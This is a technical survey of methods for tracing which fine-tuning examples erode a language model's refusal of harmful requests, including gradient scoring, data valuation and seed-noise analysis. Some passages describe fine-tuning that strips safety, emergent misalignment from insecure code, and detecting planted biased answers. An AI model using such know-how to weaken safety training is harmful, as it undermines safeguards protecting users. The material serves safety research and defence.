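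Llama-2-7B was first given safety training on the selected demonstrations and then fine-tuned on school maths problems, with harmful examples making up between 0% and 30% of the data. On average, a moderation model judged 61.6% of the answers to harmful prompts unsafe when the safety training used 5,000 selected demonstrations, compared with 65.1% for 5,000 random ones and 62.1% for all 11,604. The selection matched the full set with less than half the data, but its advantage over a random sample of the same size was modest. In a comparison of three models, the full set did slightly better than the selection, with 59.0% unsafe answers against 60.0%.

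Selection took 3.87 hours and cut each later round of safety training from 3.01 to 1.29 hours, so a developer would save time overall from the third round onwards. Such rankings depend on the kind of attack the algorithm simulates, so a demonstration with a low weight might still protect against another kind.

### Ranking by the size of the gradient

Gradient scores can also be computed without anchors. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rank examples by the length of the gradient, ‖∇ℓ(z)‖, and ignore its direction. They hypothesize that a large gradient marks an example whose response differs greatly from what the safety-trained model would write, so learning it tends to undo that training.

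They selected 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples in different ways and fine-tuned two models on each selection.

| Examples used | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

In a longer test, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in turn and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over the four stages and three seeds. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ASR was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with a random 20%, 10.2% with the 20% whose gradient sizes were nearest the median, and 8.4% with the 20% that had the smallest gradients. The order was the same for two other models. Accuracy on the new tasks was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower with the smallest-gradient examples than with those near the median, so Bach and colleagues recommend the examples near the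 median by default. Computing the gradients added 51% to the training compute.

Two results suggest that barely changing the model is only part of the reason that examples with small gradients leave refusal intact. Models trained on the middle fifth learned the new tasks about as well as models trained on everything. Capping the size of every update, which should help if large steps are the whole problem, lowered Qwen's ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%.

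Bach and colleagues found that the examples with large gradients were mainly tasks with short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally reply at length. This may be the same bias towards short responses that He and colleagues removed by normalising. If so, part of what He and colleagues treated as a nuisance is a sign of risk.

Gradient length has no sign, so it isn't a safety value. If a model's refusals have already weakened, a refusal demonstration would differ from what the model tends to write and would probably have a large gradient. A filter that removes examples with large gradients might therefore delete the ones that could repair the damage.

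### Filtering a dataset of 939,343 examples

The largest test so far is *Follow the Gradient*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the data company DatologyAI. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, makes gradient scores quick enough to filter a complete post-training dataset. In each layer it uses, it compresses an example's gradient to a 32 × 32 table and approximates this table as the product of two lists, u and v, with 32 numbers each. The similarity between a training example and an anchor a is then

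Σ (u · uₐ)(v · vₐ),

where the sum runs over the layers. SimpleLoRIF is a simplification of LoRIF, an influence-function method, and it omits the inverse Hessian because filtering needs only a ranking.

The method also reduces computation by using only the last four of the model's transformer blocks, the repeated units that process the text one after another. Gradient calculation runs backwards from the output, so it can stop after those four. The researchers chose this number by testing how well the scores predicted which maths questions a model would start answering correctly after training. Four blocks did better than two, while six or eight added little. The researchers didn't run this comparison for refusal.

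They applied the method to Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. Processing all of it with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about eight GPU-hours. The regression datamodel described earlier would need about 15,000 GPU-hours for 10,000 examples. They used 43,469 unsafe responses from the safety dataset SafeRLHF as anchors and grouped them into clusters. They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to a cluster and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

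Each comparison instead removed 20% of the examples at random, by a judge model's score for unsafe content, or by a reimplementation of He and colleagues' two-anchor score. The table gives ASRs, averaged over three seeds, under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful prompt.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B (%) | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Olmo 2 1B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
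|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random removal | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Judge model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Two-anchor score | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu's headline ASR reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. Qwen's ASR fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, a drop of 10.7 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the small Llama model and 7.0 for Olmo. Random removal changed these three ASRs by between 0.3 and 4.3 points, so the effect of SafeTulu is probably real. The evidence is weaker for the 8B model, where SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 4.7 points and random removal alone lowered it by 2.0.

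SafeTulu lowered the attack success rate by 3.0 to 6.7 points across the four models under ActorBreaker, an attack that approaches a harmful topic gradually over a conversation. Over-refusal didn't rise consistently, which suggests that the models weren't simply refusing more of everything. Most capability scores changed little.

For the small Llama model, the ASR fell from 38.0% to 35.0% when the researchers removed 5% of the data, to 33.7% at 10% and to 30.3% at 20%, but rose to 39.0% at 40%. The examples ranked between the top 20% and 40% therefore seem to have protected refusal on balance, even though the score placed them among the riskier ones. With the judge model, the lowest ASR was 35.0%, at 10% removal.

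The filter also removed many of Tulu 3's safety-training examples, including 39% of those from WildJailbreak and 41% of those from WildGuardMix, about twice the overall removal rate. One was a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. SafeTulu's anchors were all unsafe responses, with no safe ones to subtract, so some refusals may have scored high because their prompts resembled the anchors' prompts. The ASR still fell, and a filter that kept refusals might lower it further.

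Surprisingly, then, the two-anchor score did worse overall. Besides using different anchors, SimpleLoRIF compares each example with clusters instead of a single average. *Follow the Gradient* doesn't test these differences separately, so its results don't show that safe anchors are unnecessary.

The researchers looked for patterns in what the filter had removed. In NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems, it removed examples containing a Python error message at 1.71 times the usual rate. In another source, it removed simple requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the usual rate and kept most problems about differential equations. The researchers suggest that examples which reach an answer with little elaboration may reinforce a general habit of complying immediately. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11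 major subsets. The researchers stress that these are only correlations. Removing just the error messages and retraining would test whether they contribute to the weaker refusal.

### Tracing harmful answers back to insecure code

*Follow the Gradient* also includes a harder test. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The DatologyAI researchers asked whether they could use gradients to connect those answers to the code that caused them.

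Researchers took two models that others had already fine-tuned on insecure code, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral. They collected harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to programming, and used these as anchors to score 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They evaluated the scores using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, where 0.5 is chance.

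When the gradients came from the same models before they had trained on insecure code, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. In this experiment, gradients could help explain the damage afterwards but would have been little use for predicting it. The controls also don't rule out that each fine-tuned model's gradients differed between the insecure examples and the matched secure ones simply because the model had trained on the former but not the latter.

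The results of swapping anchors between the models are a reason for some caution. With Qwen's harmful answers as anchors, scores from the fine-tuned Mistral model still had an AUC of 0.832. With Mistral's harmful answers as anchors, scores from the fine-tuned Qwen model had an AUC of 0.247, far below chance. An auditor using that second combination would have flagged mostly the secure code.

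## Do the values hold when the random seed changes?

The definitions above treat v(S) as a single number, but fine-tuning on the same examples with two different seeds gives two different models, and usually two different refusal rates. The seed determines the order of the training data and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. If refusal varies by several points between seeds, an example worth half a point could look protective in one experiment and harmful in another.

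### One run or the whole procedure

Whether this variation counts as error depends on the question. An auditor may want to know why one particular model answers harmful requests. That model's seed, r, is then a fixed fact, and the relevant effect of example i is

vᵣ(D) − vᵣ(D \ {i}).

A developer who plans to filter the data and retrain with a new seed needs the average over seeds instead:

E[v(D)] − E[v(D \ {i})].

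An example could be worth +3 points in one run, −3 in another and zero on average. MAGIC and In-Run Data Shapley estimate its value in a single run, while a datamodel fitted to runs with many seeds estimates its average value.

Even measuring an example's effect on a single run requires a convention for removing it. Deleting the example moves later examples into different batches, so the new run differs from the old one in more than the missing example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) avoids this by leaving the example in its batch and multiplying its loss by zero.

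### Four sources of variation

An estimate of the average effect can be wrong because of the training seeds, the subsets the estimator happened to sample, the choice of test prompts, or the judge's mistakes. More training runs reduce only some of these errors.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how the seed affects refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 14,624 examples from Dolly or Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination, and tested every model on 440 harmful requests. Fine-tuning made the models clearly less safe in all four combinations. But after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. This was the widest gap they found, with a standard deviation of about four points. Some of the gap came from randomness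 in generating the answers, since repeated tests of the same model also gave different scores.

Seeds matter about as much on some ordinary tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances in accuracy equivalent to standard deviations of 4.3 points on one inference task and 0.3 on a task with far more data. The spread across seeds can also be much larger, as with the 17.4 points for the Dolly examples that He and colleagues ranked riskiest.

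Sampling error in the estimator would remain even if training were deterministic. A Shapley estimate from 100 random orders uses only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, and retraining on the same subsets with new seeds doesn't add new subsets. The sign changes found with FreeShap had a different cause, because the researchers changed the data around each example.

The test prompts are also a sample. The standard error is 2.0 points with 440 prompts and an ASR of 78%, but 11 points with 20 prompts and an ASR of 50%, as in one of Pan and colleagues' tests. Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because hard prompts are hard for both. However, a refusal demonstration about fraud may affect only the answers about fraud, so its measured value depends on how many fraud prompts the test contains.

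Averaging may not remove the judge's errors, however many models the developer trains. Fraser and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a true change of five percentage points will look like four. The problem is worse if the error rate depends on style, because an example that changes only the wording of refusals could seem to change how often the model refuses.

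### How many runs one example takes

Suppose a developer trains n models with an example and n without it, all with different seeds, and the utility has a standard deviation of s between runs. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level detects an effect when the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold, the true effect d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

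d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 (s/d)².

With s = 5 points and d = 0.5, this gives about 1,570 runs with the example and the same number without it. At 15 minutes each, the 3,140 runs would take 785 GPU-hours for one example. Testing all 10,000 examples against a shared set of full-dataset runs would take about 3.9 million GPU-hours.

Half a point would also be an unusually large effect. Detecting the average effect of −0.005 points assumed earlier would take 15.7 million runs per arm. Testing 10,000 examples at the 5% level would also produce about 500 false alarms if none had an effect. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm to 5% would require nearly four times as many runs.

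By the same formula, an experiment with five seeds per arm can detect only effects of about 1.8 times s or larger, which is nine points when s is 5 and 31 points when s is 17.4. Five seeds are therefore enough to confirm a large difference between two selected datasets, but they provide almost no information about the effect of a single example.

Using the same seeds in both arms could help. If the utilities of paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, the developer would need only a tenth as many runs. But training can amplify small changes in the data, so the correlation may be much lower.

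### A true effect that is mostly noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested how often a leave-one-out effect can be distinguished from this noise. They retrained small image classifiers without each training image in turn, using 150 handwritten digits in some experiments and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs in others. In the main experiments they trained ten models with each image and ten without, and took five late checkpoints from every run. They used a t-test to check whether removing the image had changed the loss on each test image, where a p-value near zero means a consistent effect. The table shows the average p-values when the starting weights were fixed and the composition of the training batches varied.

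| Model | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.025 | 0.623 |
| Three-layer network | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | 0.786 | 0.777 |

Starting weights mattered more than batches. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the starting weights, the two-layer network's average p-value on digits rose from 0.025 to 0.331. Fine-tuning a chat model always begins from the same pretrained weights, which removes much of this variation. But the LoRA experiment, which most resembles fine-tuning, had the noisiest effects, even though it trained no more weights than the three-layer network.

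The p-values are more useful for comparing models than as literal probabilities. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages near 0.8 suggest that the test was too conservative.

The study also found that gradient scores can be stable across seeds when the effect they estimate is not. On the digits with varied starting weights, the cosine similarity between gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effect it was supposed to estimate. The average score also did not correlate with the average effect. Consistent rankings are therefore weak evidence of accuracy. This caution also applies to *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which reports highly consistent rankings across seeds for the training samples behind induction heads, components that help a model continue repeated patterns.

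Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test images with consistent effects, and they recommend using attribution only for such pairs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy", so a poor match with a few retrained models doesn't prove that an attribution method is wrong. The two positions are compatible, since even ten training runs with an image and ten without it may be far too few to measure its average effect.

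### Examples that change the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with and without an example. Suppose every run ends with a refusal rate of 80% when a certain example is present. Without it, half the runs end at 70% and half at 90%. The average leave-one-out effect is zero, but a developer who can do only one run has a good reason to keep the example, because it removes the risk of ending at 70%.

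They found such cases in small experiments. In a regression with one input variable, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make the output less variable while hardly changing its average, and retraining confirmed both effects. Finding such examples by retraining alone would take many runs, since an estimate of s from five runs has a typical error of about 35%.

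*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) treats influence as a hypothesis test. If a coin toss decided whether to remove an example before training, the example's influence would be how reliably an observer could tell, from the model's test result alone, whether it was in the data. If the results with and without the example follow normal distributions with the same spread, the size of this influence is μ = d/s, and the number of runs per arm in the power calculation becomes 15.7/μ². The half-point example has a μ of only 0.1.

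A single number doesn't always fully describe an example's effect. Panda and colleagues imagine one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points and another whose removal raises it by one point in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but a developer who trains once would rather delete the first example, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would rather delete the second. They prove that as the number of nearly identical training steps grows, the test approaches the normal case, where μ suffices. Real fine-tuning may have too few steps, or steps that differ too much, for this to hold exactly.

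The f-INE algorithm avoids retraining. At 100 checkpoints in one run, it compares the gradient of a test question with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. It then estimates μ from how distinguishable the two sets of similarities are. So the score reflects variation between the steps of one run, not between seeds, despite the definition.

To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on instructions that included 50 answers biased against Joe Biden. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the planted answers, compared with 44% for LESS. The f-INE scores also varied less between runs, with an average coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) 64% below that of LESS. But this ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, which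 is common for cosine similarities. f-INE also takes the largest of many estimates of μ, which pushes its scores away from zero, so some of the apparent stability may come from the calculation. The experiment concerned political opinions, so it doesn't show whether f-INE would work for refusal.

### Different prompts, different scores

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* shows how much safety scores can change while the model stays the same. Its refusal regression uses 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into simpler parts. The researchers kept the features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used the log-probability of "I can't" to represent refusal.

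Let W be the regression's weights. The simulated training step on each fine-tuning example changes both the features and the refusal probabilities on the test prompts. From these changes the researchers calculated the shift in the weights, ΔW, and gave the example the score

ΔW · W.

A positive score means that the example reinforces the existing weights. Many of the largest weights are negative, and making them more negative predicts less refusal, so the score isn't a safety value.

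The researchers drew three samples of 2,000 harmful prompts and fitted a new regression to each. Any two regressions shared two to four of their top five features and 11 to 14 of their top 20. The researchers also compared the scores of refusal demonstrations and harmless examples using Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. It ranged from −1.04 to 0.20, so even the direction of the gap depended on the sample. The chat model and the fine-tuning examples stayed the same, so the variation came from the test prompts, not from training seeds.

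Larger samples gave steadier results. Rankings of the fine-tuning examples based on two sets of harmful prompts, one of 5,326 and the other of 3,986, were similar, with a correlation of 0.862, though the sets had many prompts in common. A set of 5,000 prompts, half of them harmless, separated the two kinds of example better, with a Cohen's d of 0.72. A plain refusal rate would need fewer prompts, because it doesn't require estimating 75 weights.

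The study also retrained the model, but with only one seed. Two researchers looked for refusal demonstrations that seemed to act through irrelevant features and removed 34. Over-refusal fell from 38 to 28 of 100 harmless prompts, while refusal of harmful prompts fell only from 97 to 96 of 100. Removing 34 refusal demonstrations at random might also have reduced over-refusal, but the study didn't test this.

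### Why Banzhaf rankings tolerate more noise

Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue, which means it tolerates the most noise by this measure. The safety margin is defined for pairs of examples i and j where adding i instead of j gives a utility at least τ higher on average at every set size. It is the smallest total error that could reverse the ranking of such a pair, where the total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the utilities of all subsets.

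The difference between the values of i and j is a weighted sum of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over all sets S that contain neither. Errors do the most damage on the sets with the largest weights. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on one set, so errors in just two utilities can reverse its ranking. The Banzhaf value weights all the sets equally and has no such weak point. With 20 examples, the safety margin of the Shapley value is 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the margin of the Banzhaf value is 512 times as large.

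The theorem covers the worst possible errors, but it assumes exact values computed from every subset and a gap of at least τ at every set size. Its margin is also smaller than it looks, because it limits the total error across all subsets, and 20 examples have over a million subsets. The guarantee fails once the typical error per subset exceeds half of τ. For two examples half a point apart, that limit is 0.25 points, far below the five points assumed for refusal. Errors from random seeds partly cancel, so a real ranking may stay the same under much more noise, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

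Wang and Jia also tested this on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained networks with five seeds on each sampled subset and calculated five sets of values. The average rank correlation between these sets was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out.

They acknowledge that the estimators contributed to this gap. Each method used 50,000 subsets, which gives only 25 measurements per image for the Shapley estimates because they rely on random orderings of the images. Their Banzhaf estimator compares the average utility of subsets with and without an image, so it uses every subset to value every image. The five sets of values came from the same subsets, so their agreement shows stability across seeds but doesn't rule out a sampling error they all share.

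This estimator would need far fewer runs, because it uses each run to value every example. If the utilities of random half-size subsets had a standard deviation of five points, 3,140 runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point Banzhaf value for each of the 10,000 examples. Because the subsets differ in content as well as in seed, the true standard deviation would be larger, and a developer would learn more from training on a new subset than from repeating an old one with a new seed.

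Banzhaf rankings also seem less sensitive to the choice of utility. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares them with Shapley and Beta(4,1) rankings on ordinary classification tasks, and the Banzhaf rankings were the most stable on practically every dataset.

### Why groups are easier to value

Suppose 20 examples each lower refusal by half a point and their effects add up, so together they lower it by ten points. If s is still five, the formula gives about four runs per arm instead of 1,570. In general, a group of k examples with equal, additive effects needs 1/k² as many runs as one example. If the effects have random signs, they partly cancel, and the group typically needs 1/k as many.

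*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the kinds of text among the 5% of examples that contributed most to training, and among the 5% that contributed least, were broadly the same across three pretraining seeds. This held for models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, except in one run where training failed. The study measured contributions to pretraining, not to refusal, but the results suggest that a developer could value sources or topics more reliably than single examples.

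If a developer estimates noisy values for 10,000 examples and selects the 100 with the lowest estimates, the selection will favour examples whose errors happened to be strongly negative. The sum of their estimated values will overstate the harm they do, so the developer should measure the group's effect in new runs with new seeds.

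## What happens when examples matter only in combination?

The estimate that a group of 20 examples needs far fewer runs than a single one assumed that their effects add up. Often they don't. To measure this for two examples i and j, take a set S that contains neither and compute

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S).

This number, the interaction of i and j, is zero when their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

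Two examples are redundant if their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects. B and C, the near-duplicates in the three-example dataset, each lower refusal by ten points alone but by only 12 together, so their interaction is +8. Two examples are complementary if their joint effect is larger than the sum. Suppose one example explains that a slang term means a forged cheque, and another demonstrates refusing to help forge cheques. Neither alone would make the model refuse a request phrased in the slang, but together they might. There is a threshold if examples of some kind have no effect until enough of them accumulate. A model might still refuse after training on nine harmless answers in a certain style and stop refusing after ten.

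### Twenty interchangeable examples

Suppose a dataset contains 20 interchangeable examples, and refusal collapses if at least k of them are in the training set. Let the utility be 0 if refusal collapses and 1 otherwise. An example then has a marginal contribution of −1 if exactly k − 1 of the other 19 are present, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 10, the leave-one-out effect is 0, because removing one example leaves 19, still more than 10. The Shapley value averages an example's effect over all orders in which the 20 examples can be added. The tenth example added causes the whole collapse, and each example has a 1 in 20 chance of being tenth, so its value is −0.05. The Banzhaf value averages an example's effect over all 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets of the other 19 examples. Adding the example causes the collapse only in the 92,378 sets that contain exactly nine examples, so its value is −0.176.

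With k = 5, the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value stay the same, but only 3,876 sets contain exactly four of the others, so the Banzhaf value shrinks to −0.0074. The examples are more dangerous than before, since five now cause the harm that previously took ten, yet their Banzhaf value is 24 times smaller because a random half of the data nearly always contains five of the others already, so adding one more makes no difference.

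A datamodel's slopes depend on the inclusion rate in the same way. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, prove that without a penalty, an example's slope is its average marginal contribution when every other example enters the training set independently with probability p. Here that is

−C(19, k − 1) pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(19, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 examples from 19.

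| Inclusion rate | Slope, k = 5 | Slope, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.080 | −0.000032 |
| 20% | −0.218 | −0.0051 |
| 50% | −0.0074 | −0.176 |
| 75% | −0.0000011 | −0.0066 |
| 90% | −0.0000000000025 | −0.0000036 |

Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels at the first four of these rates. A developer interested in behavior near the full dataset might prefer 90%, but with k = 10 that datamodel would not reveal the problem. Deleting 11 of the 20 examples from the full dataset restores refusal, but adding up their slopes gives a predicted improvement of 0.00004, about 25,000 times too small. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in threshold cases like this one, the error can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

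They also suggest a partial fix. If the probability of refusal is an S-shaped function of how many such examples are present, its log-odds, log(p(refusal) / (1 − p(refusal))), can be a linear function of that number, and the effects then add up. This is another reason to use log-odds or a margin as the utility instead of a refusal rate. However, this may help least for the prompts that matter most, which are those a model is about to start answering. In their experiments, linear datamodels fitted worst for test examples near the decision boundary, which is where those prompts would be.

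A developer can estimate how far the utility is from additive without fitting a datamodel. Saunshi and colleagues train models on pairs of random subsets that overlap by a known amount and compare the models' outputs. Additive effects make the outputs agree in proportion to the overlap, and pairwise interactions make them agree in proportion to its square, so testing a few different overlaps is enough to separate the two. The number of training runs needed depends on the desired precision, not the size of the dataset.

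### Slow drift, then collapse

Real fine-tuning shows some evidence of thresholds. As described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B lost most of its safety only after its weights had drifted far in a harmful direction. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed the same pattern on both Dolly and Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed it on Dolly, but its safety declined more evenly on Alpaca, so a sharp collapse isn't universal.

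They turned this observation into a risk score called SQSD, which measures how far each example would push the weights in the harmful direction. They first fine-tune the model on 3,000 unsafe examples, from either the Aegis or the BeaverTails dataset, and record the change in the weights as the danger direction. Training on preferences for safe answers gives a safety direction in the same way. They then calculate the update ΔWₘ that one gradient step on example z would make to each weight matrix m. The score is

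Σ [ (ΔWₘ / ‖ΔWₘ‖) · dₘ − (ΔWₘ / ‖ΔWₘ‖) · sₘ ],

where dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the matrices. A high score marks a risky example. This is a gradient score like those of He and colleagues, but it compares updates with the results of whole training runs instead of with the gradients of a few anchor responses.

Wang and colleagues compute the danger projection with updates that start from a late checkpoint of an earlier fine-tuning run rather than from the original chat model, because safety is more sensitive to drift at some points than at others. With an insensitive starting point, the attack success rate after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples ranked riskiest dropped from 71% to 38%. The researchers sometimes chose another checkpoint when scores from the most sensitive one failed to predict the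 damage. Some of the reported accuracy therefore comes from picking checkpoints that worked, which an auditor with no retrained models to compare against couldn't do.

The full test covered three models, two datasets and two danger directions. In 10 of these 12 combinations, ASR fell at every step from the riskiest to the safest of five sets of 1,000 examples. The riskiest and safest sets differed by 49.9 points on average. A reward model that used only the text of the examples produced a gap of 43.8 points, but it put all five sets in order in just one of six cases, as did the two-anchor gradient score. The results don't include the spread across seeds, and there are signs of instability. When Wang and colleagues tested the Qwen models trained on Alpaca with a different set of harmful prompts, the middle set had an ASR of 76.0%, compared with 18.7% on the main test and 70.0% for the riskiest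 set on the same new prompts.

Both directions and the normalisation were necessary. With only the danger direction, the ranking still separated the extremes but lost the order in between. Without normalisation, the middle set did the most damage, because short responses have large gradients and dominated the top of the list. Short responses weren't dangerous in themselves, since the 1,000 Dolly examples with the shortest responses, three tokens on average, produced an ASR of only 1.8%. This result counts against the idea, suggested by Bach and colleagues' experiments, that a large gradient is itself a sign of risk.

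The rankings also carried over to other models and training methods.

| Scores from → model fine-tuned | ASR, riskiest to safest set (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → Qwen3-8B | 42.6, 27.3, 6.6, 3.8, 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6, 71.1, 33.6, 28.4, 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-14B | 55.1, 22.2, 9.8, 9.8, 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-32B | 28.9, 9.8, 8.0, 2.6, 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA → full fine-tuning | 10.7, 7.8, 5.3, 3.8, 2.6 |

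This is better evidence for using a small model as a stand-in than the pretraining experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues, because it concerns safety directly. The scores transfer less reliably at the safe end of the ranking. Fine-tuning Llama on the Dolly examples that Qwen's scores ranked safest produced an ASR of 28.0%, compared with 4.7% for those that Llama's own scores ranked safest.

### Why an additive score can still rank examples

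SQSD gives each example a fixed score, independent of the others, while the damage seems to depend heavily on how much drift has accumulated. Both can be true if the drift adds up across examples and refusal is a steep function of the total. Suppose refusal collapses when the total drift passes 6. A thousand examples that each add 0.010 produce a drift of 10 and a collapse, while a thousand that each add 0.004 produce a drift of 4 and hardly any damage. The scores rank the two sets correctly, but they don't show that 2,000 examples of the safer kind would produce a drift of 8 and also cause a collapse.

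This account fits the results of Wang and colleagues, since all the sets they ranked were the same size. But even the drift is only roughly additive. When they increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000, the final drift rose only from about 8 to 12, while the model's safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. A developer can therefore use an additive score to tell which of two equally large sets is riskier, but not to determine how many examples can safely be included.

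### Scoring pairs

Interaction indices extend the Shapley value to pairs. The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of i and j over all sets S of other examples, giving each set size the same total weight. For B and C, the interaction is +8 when S is empty and +3 when it contains A, so the index is +5.5.

The index can miss a threshold completely. In the 20-example case, two examples are complementary when k − 2 of the others are present, because both are needed to cross the threshold, and the interaction is −1. When k − 1 of the others are present, either one is enough, and the interaction is +1. These cancel, so the index is zero for every pair for any k from 2 to 19. The Shapley–Taylor index avoids this by giving each example only the effect it has alone, which is zero here, and dividing the rest of the collapse equally among the 190 pairs. An auditor would learn that the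 damage comes from combinations but not the value of k, since the numbers are the same for any k from 2 to 20. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies Shapley interactions to how models work, not to the value of training data.

Adding pairwise terms to a datamodel is more direct. For the three-example dataset, it reduces the largest error from 2.75 points to 0.625. But 10,000 examples form almost 50 million pairs, and fitting them without a penalty takes at least one run per coefficient. At 15 minutes per run, that is 12.5 million GPU-hours. A pool of 200 examples would take about 20,100 runs, or 670 GPU-hours at two minutes each.

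A formula can replace the retraining. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, start from the usual influence estimate uᵢ of how much example i shifts the weights. To the sum of the individual influences they add

(1/2N²) Σ Σ uᵢᵀ H uⱼ,

where N is the number of training examples, H describes how the test loss curves, and the sums run over the group. Two examples that shift the weights similarly get a large pairwise term. The researchers then select data one example at a time, penalising candidates that overlap with those already chosen. Each step needs only one comparison per candidate, because the method keeps a running total for the selected set.

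Heo and colleagues used this formula to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks, the fine-tuned models scored 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random data and 61.2 for LESS. The same influence scores without the pairwise term, which corrects for overlap between examples, led to a score of 57.3, worse than choosing at random. The tasks tested ordinary skills such as arithmetic and reading, so the size of any benefit for refusal is unknown. The formula also describes the loss only near the current weights. If a model has already stopped refusing, the probability of refusal may be almost flat near those weights, and neither the gradient nor the curvature would show how many examples a developer has to remove.

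### Valuing groups

Treating all 20 interchangeable examples as one group solves the threshold problem. Removing the group changes the utility from 0 to 1, so the group correctly gets a leave-one-out effect of −1. But if the developer splits the examples into two groups of ten and k is 10, removing either group still leaves enough examples to cause a collapse, so both groups get an effect of zero. Grouping helps only when the substitutes are in the same group, which sorting by source or topic doesn't guarantee.

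Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, learned which texts substitute for one another. They trained a language model briefly on each of 80,000 pairs of texts and measured the change in loss. They then trained a smaller model to predict this change as the first text's influence plus the second's multiplied by a weight, which is lower when the two texts are similar. To make selection from a large dataset feasible, they sorted it into 10,000 clusters and accounted for overlap only within each cluster.

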